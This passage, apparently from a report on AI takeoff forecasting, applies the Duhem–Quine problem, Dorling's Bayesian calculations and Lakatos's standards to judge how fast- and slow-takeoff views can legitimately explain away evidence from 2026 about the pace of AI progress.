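Under Lifland and colleagues' model, a speed-up like Anthropic's had a less than 4% chance. When METR reported one, Lifland and colleagues searched the model for the fault but could not say which premise was wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty early in the twentieth century. A physicist can derive a prediction from a hypothesis only with further premises about instruments, surrounding conditions and other laws. A failed prediction therefore shows that there is an error somewhere in the hypothesis or these premises, but not where it is.

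The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts one of Duhem's examples, Foucault's test of whether light consists of particles or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found the reverse. Duhem thought physicists could still have kept the particle theory by changing their assumptions about how water acts on the particles. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, holding that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough others. Philosophers therefore call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

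Giving up an auxiliary assumption is sometimes the right response to contrary evidence. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach when Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, proposing a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

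Both takeoff hypotheses depend on auxiliary assumptions. Fast takeoff predicts a rising pace of AI progress in 2026 only if AI already does enough of the research. Slow takeoff predicts a steady pace only if growth in companies' other inputs has not sped up and AI's tools have not suddenly improved. If the observed pace contradicts either prediction, supporters of that hypothesis can reject one of its assumptions and keep the hypothesis.

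### How much blame the hypothesis takes

Given some starting probabilities, Bayes' theorem shows how much a failed prediction should reduce confidence in a theory and in the auxiliary assumptions used to derive the prediction. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) uses a case from astronomy. Observers had found that the Moon was gradually speeding up, and Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation. Once corrected, it disagreed with the observations, but only if influences such as tidal friction were assumed to be too small to matter. Astronomers attributed the disagreement to that assumption and continued to trust Newton's theory.

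Dorling gives Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, and treats them as independent. If both are true, the observation is impossible. If the auxiliary is false, an unknown influence can account for the observation, so Dorling sets its probability to 1, since only the relative sizes matter here. If the auxiliary is true and Newton is wrong, some rival theory has to explain the Moon's motion, and Dorling estimates that only 2% of the rivals, weighted by plausibility, could.

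| Newton's theory | Other influences negligible | Probability beforehand | Probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. The cases where Newton's theory is true contribute 0.36 to that total, so the theory's probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.36/0.4012, or about 0.897. The cases where the auxiliary is true contribute 0.0012, so its probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.003.

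The theory loses little probability even if it starts out less probable than the auxiliary. If the starting probabilities are reversed, to 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, they fall to 0.56 and 0.067. The auxiliary still loses far more because the rivals to Newton's theory could not explain the observation either.

The philosopher Michael Strevens (2001), whose work Gershman (2019) cites alongside Dorling's, analysed a case in which the observation matters only because it rules out the combination of theory and auxiliary. The theory's new probability is then

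P(T) × (1 − P(A)) ÷ (1 − P(T) × P(A))

where *T* is the theory and *A* an independent auxiliary. Dorling's method gives the same result if all the rivals can explain the observation, instead of 2% of them.

| Theory and auxiliary beforehand | Afterwards, if 2% of rivals explain the observation | Afterwards, if all rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.897 and 0.003 | 0.78 and 0.13 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.56 and 0.067 | 0.13 and 0.78 |

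When all the rival theories can explain the observation, the starting probabilities determine whether the theory being tested or an auxiliary assumption loses more credibility, and reversing them reverses the result. Dorling thinks this is the usual situation in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall, but they rose, as nearly every rival theory expected, so the rise was bound to seriously damage the credibility of Marx's theory.

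Takeoff resembles Marx's case more than Newton's. Slow takeoff easily explains a steady pace, and fast takeoff easily explains a speed-up, so neither side can blame an auxiliary assumption for contrary evidence without its own view becoming less probable. Suppose a reader gives fast takeoff 30% and is considering the auxiliary assumption that AI's help would already have steepened the public trend by late 2026. If the reader had given that assumption a 10% chance, the steady trend lowers fast takeoff to 28%, as in this report's own estimate. If the reader had given it 60%, fast takeoff falls to 15%. People who would have said 60% beforehand can't claim the smaller drop afterwards.

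### What makes a repair legitimate

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that Dorling's "homework problem can be done in reverse". Swapping all the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary reverses the verdict, and the calculation can't show which numbers are right. Mayo would blame an auxiliary only after the claim that it is false has passed a severe test of its own. Until then, we can say only that the observation does not show the theory to be wrong, which is a much weaker conclusion than that the auxiliary has a probability of 0.003.

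The philosopher Imre Lakatos divided a research programme into a *hard core* of central claims and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. In his view, scientists may defend the core by changing the belt, but each change should predict something that neither rival programmes nor common opinion would lead people to expect, and some of these predictions should come true. A programme that meets this standard is progressive. It is degenerating if its changes only explain what people already know or if their new predictions keep failing.

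The Neptune hypothesis passes this test because astronomers could use it to calculate where to look for the planet. The Vulcan hypothesis was also reasonable, but its prediction failed. Lakatos set no deadline for confirming a prediction. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should shift slightly as the Earth moves, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published. Someone who says "not yet" may therefore be right. The best one can do is ask what they expect in the meantime, whether they said so in advance, and what would change their mind.

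### A hidden ability

Proponents of fast takeoff can account for contrary evidence by assuming a hidden ability that people can hardly increase but AI could, as a comment on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* proposed. The commenter suggested that an AI might learn from fewer experiments, train itself in skills that only become useful a million steps later, or quickly develop theory that would take people a thousand years.

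The commenter wrote this in response to a list from January 2026, so it was not an attempt to explain away METR's report or that autumn's steady public trend. It also implies that progress should accelerate once some system starts to scale the ability, even if earlier returns to research were low. The weakness is that nobody has to say in advance which ability it is, so any AI that fails to take off can be said to have lacked it.

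The commenter accepts that each more capable system that does not take off slightly lowers the probability of a software-only takeoff. If the ability needed for one were equally likely to appear at any of ten successive levels of capability, passing three levels without a takeoff would lower a 30% probability to 23%, and passing five would lower it to 18%. The wait also has a limit, because if AI companies first earn tens of trillions of dollars and buy a hundred times as much compute, a later takeoff would no longer clearly be due to software alone.

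This commenter thinks a software-only takeoff would be impossible without the ability. On that view, someone who gives the ability a 40% chance can't give fast takeoff a higher one. In the growth models, fast takeoff doesn't require the ability, only high enough returns or a large enough initial jump.

### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the brain to inform AI safety, thinks the intelligence explosion won't happen until there is a new AI paradigm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he returns to the older scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time with very little compute. He expects the algorithm to be similar to the brain's, and guesses that once it does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of research. He estimates that more than 95% of people working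 on AI alignment, safety and governance instead see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

In about 2023, Byrnes already expected language models to level off as assistants to skilled people rather than replacements for them, so he did not invent this view to explain the calm of 2026. He doubted that the models could repeatedly invent useful concepts and correct their own inconsistencies without going astray. In August 2025, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) repeated the prediction that language models would plateau.

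This was a risky prediction, and it became harder to defend in 2026, when language models settled famous open problems in mathematics. Those models are at least well above the level most people had in mind in 2023. They have not yet founded new fields, as Ord noted, so the prediction is not refuted. Byrnes himself wrote that anyone who had not expected language models to improve so fast was obliged to update their views.

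Commenters on Byrnes's essay argued that a weaker version of any new paradigm would come first, and that companies could combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition. One added that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so parts of the brain's algorithm should be useful on their own. Byrnes answered that AI researchers already know the parts that would help language models, and that a half-finished version of the new paradigm would do nothing language models can't do. He conceded that overlooked breakthroughs with huge profit potential are rare, but pointed to examples such as wheels on suitcases.

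Even if Byrnes is right, his claim differs from fast takeoff as defined here, because human researchers could do 30 person-years of work in a few months, before AI did most AI research. His argument also makes favourable evidence irrelevant. Someone who dismisses a flat trend because language models are the wrong kind of AI can't then cite Anthropic's doubled pace or the hidden ability as a sign of fast takeoff.

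### A takeoff that has not begun

The simplest defence of fast takeoff is that it concerns what happens after AI does most AI research, which AI doesn't do yet. This defence isn't ad hoc, since Yudkowsky placed the threshold there in 2008. It adds little to what must be assumed, because the growth models also predict that the feedback loop between AI and AI research is weak at this stage. But the lack of abrupt acceleration so far doesn't support fast takeoff, because slow takeoff predicts it too.

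The defence becomes suspect if the threshold moves. AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies. If a believer in fast takeoff would have expected that to be enough, and now says that AI must supply 72% of effective research labour, the old expectation has failed. If AI reaches 72% and the believer then raises the threshold to 100%, a second expectation will have failed. One defender of fast takeoff conceded that the smoothness of progress had been mildly surprising, which amounts to admitting that smooth progress was a little less likely if fast takeoff is true.

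Opponents of fast takeoff can move the starting point too. Some people argue that takeoff has already begun but is more uneven than anyone expected, because AI is far better at programming and mathematics than at other work. They can then count every uneventful year as part of a slow takeoff. Both sides would have to agree on a measurable starting point before they could agree on what the uneventful years show.

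### Explanations of Anthropic's speed-up

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled is the result that defenders of slow takeoff most need to explain. They can say the speed-up is temporary, which the growth equation has always allowed, but pointing this out only after the doubling does not count as predicting it. Naam had written a month earlier that there were no signs of acceleration. The explanation can still be tested, because in the slow case a single improvement in tools that quadruples everyone's output leaves the pace only about 11% above trend a year later. Defenders who call the speed-up temporary should therefore say how long they expect it to last and whether they expect the tools to keep improving in the meantime.

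Others attribute much of the speed-up to experiment compute. The January list included a warning, ten months before METR's report, that labour and compute would be hard to separate, so the doubt is not ad hoc. If they are right, a company with similar AI tools but no unusual growth in experiment compute should speed up much less. Google DeepMind, whose index has stayed steady, may be such a company, but it has not published the compute figures that would show this. Mayo's distinction applies here, because outsiders can't rule out that compute caused much of the speed-up, but nobody has shown that it did.

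Benchmarks may also exaggerate the gains. In May, Reed (2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If AI systems mostly improve whatever a computer can score, progress should be faster on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that need judgement. METR and Epoch AI both found this gap in the autumn. By Lakatos's standard, the finding supports the assumption that benchmarks exaggerate the gains, but only a little, because people already knew that reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks.

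The gap alone does not explain the speed-up. If scores had always overstated ability by the same number of points, the growth rate would still be right. To explain the whole speed-up, the overstatement would have to have grown since October 2025 by about 14 points a year, the difference between Anthropic's new rate of 29 and its old rate of 15.

### Help that only keeps up the pace

Naam also suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. This would explain how AI can do so much of a company's work without speeding up its progress. Naam published the idea in September 2026, after Anthropic's automation figures but before DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code while its progress held steady. DeepMind's report is the sort of result the idea predicts, and many people would not have expected it. METR's report is evidence against the idea,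 since help that only maintained the pace could not have doubled it.

The growth equation can be used to calculate how much AI help the idea requires. In the slow case, effective research labour has to grow about 14-fold a year to keep software doubling every 4.5 months. If staff numbers triple each year, AI has to multiply each person's productivity by about 4.7 each year. In the fast case, labour has to grow only 3.8-fold, so AI has to multiply productivity by only about 1.3. These figures leave out compute, which would reduce the AI help needed in both cases. A company could test the idea by measuring both labour uplift from AI and the pace of software progress. Slow takeoff would be favoured if uplift rose severalfold in a year while the pace stayed flat and other inputs followed their old trends. The idea would be wrong if the pace did not fall in a year when uplift did not rise.

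### Steep but still slow

A defender of slow takeoff can also accept a very steep rise and point out that it is still slow by Christiano's original 2018 definition, which requires only a four-year doubling of world output before a one-year doubling. Christiano can say this without changing his definition, but someone who has been arguing that compute will spread progress over many years is redefining slow takeoff if they switch to his definition when progress speeds up.

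The retreat is riskier than it looks because Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff rules out many scenarios. Suppose output first doubles in one year starting in January 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must already have doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If it grows by 3% in 2026, it has to grow by about 25% a year for the next three years. So if superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028 and transforms the economy soon afterwards, the takeoff will almost certainly count as fast, even if the capability curves look smooth.

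Believers in fast takeoff also have flexible definitions. Byrnes once described his view as "probably fast takeoff", meaning less than two years between common knowledge of how the relevant kind of AI works and the singularity. He added that he did not know whether others would call that fast. The two-year period has not begun under this definition, so no amount of slow progress in language models could count against his view.

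### The price of each repair

The table gives this report's estimates of how probable each repair was before the finding it explains, assuming that the hypothesis it protects is true. A low estimate means that the finding counts heavily against the hypothesis, unless the hypothesis can explain the finding in another way.

| Repair | Finding it explains | Probability beforehand | What would refute it |
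|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff needs a hidden ability | No runaway progress | 0.3 | A software-driven takeoff by AI that works much like a large human workforce |
| Takeoff needs a new kind of AI | No runaway progress | 0.15 | Language models reach superintelligence |
| Takeoff has not begun | No runaway progress | 0.9 | Evidence that AI already does most AI research |
| The speed-up is temporary | Doubled pace at Anthropic | 0.10 | The pace keeps rising for two more years with other inputs on trend |
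| Experiment compute caused it | Doubled pace at Anthropic | 0.10 | Anthropic's figures show no unusual growth in experiment compute |
| Benchmarks exaggerate it | Doubled pace at Anthropic | 0.08 | Work graded by people improves at the doubled pace too |
| AI's help only keeps up the pace | Much automation, steady progress | 0.5 | The pace holds up when AI's help stops improving |
| The rise is slow by Christiano's definition | Any steep rise | Not applicable, since it changes the claim | Output doubles in one year without a complete four-year doubling first |

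When several auxiliary assumptions could each explain the same finding, the finding is more probable because only one of them has to be true. If the three explanations of Anthropic's pace are independent, the probability that at least one holds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.92, or about 0.25. This report gave METR's finding that probability under slow takeoff, though how it divides among the three explanations is a guess. Assumptions that explain different findings must all be true together, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Believers in fast takeoff need only one assumption to explain the present calm, and the most probable is that takeoff has not begun. Adding a hidden ability or a new paradigm is unnecessary and makes their account less probable.

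### Christiano's complaint

In the exchange about AI revenue before takeoff, Christiano complained that believers in fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky in particular, do not commit to the predictions of their view. He said they allow almost anything to happen until the end, and so treat growing AI revenue as merely consistent with their view, although slow takeoff practically implies it. He anticipated the objection that, by this reasoning, nothing that happens before the end could favour fast takeoff. Suppose Alice expects the world to end on a fixed date and Bob expects it to end at some random time before then. Each day the world survives makes Bob's view less likely. Christiano thinks fast takeoff is in Bob's position, and that this does not make the method unfair.

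Byrnes, the critic in that exchange, argued in his best reply that revenue had so far confirmed only the obvious prediction of slow takeoff, that AI would become an industry worth more than $1 billion. The controversial prediction, that it would grow past $100 trillion, is still untested. Lakatos would have agreed that a theory gains no support from predicting what everyone already expects.

Christiano is still right that believers in fast takeoff should name a ceiling on revenue, even if it falls within the last tenfold increase before the economy is transformed. To commit to a prediction about speed, they would have to say what share of AI research AI must be doing, without that research speeding up, for them to give up on fast takeoff.

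Defenders of slow takeoff should give a similar number. Many of them say that compute will limit research but not how tightly, which depends on σ, the ease with which labour can replace compute. If σ is one half and labour and compute have equal weight, AI labour can speed up research at most twofold. Someone who commits to that limit could soon be proved wrong. If AI labour alone caused the doubling in the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, the limit has already been exceeded, because software progress must have more than doubled to double the overall pace.
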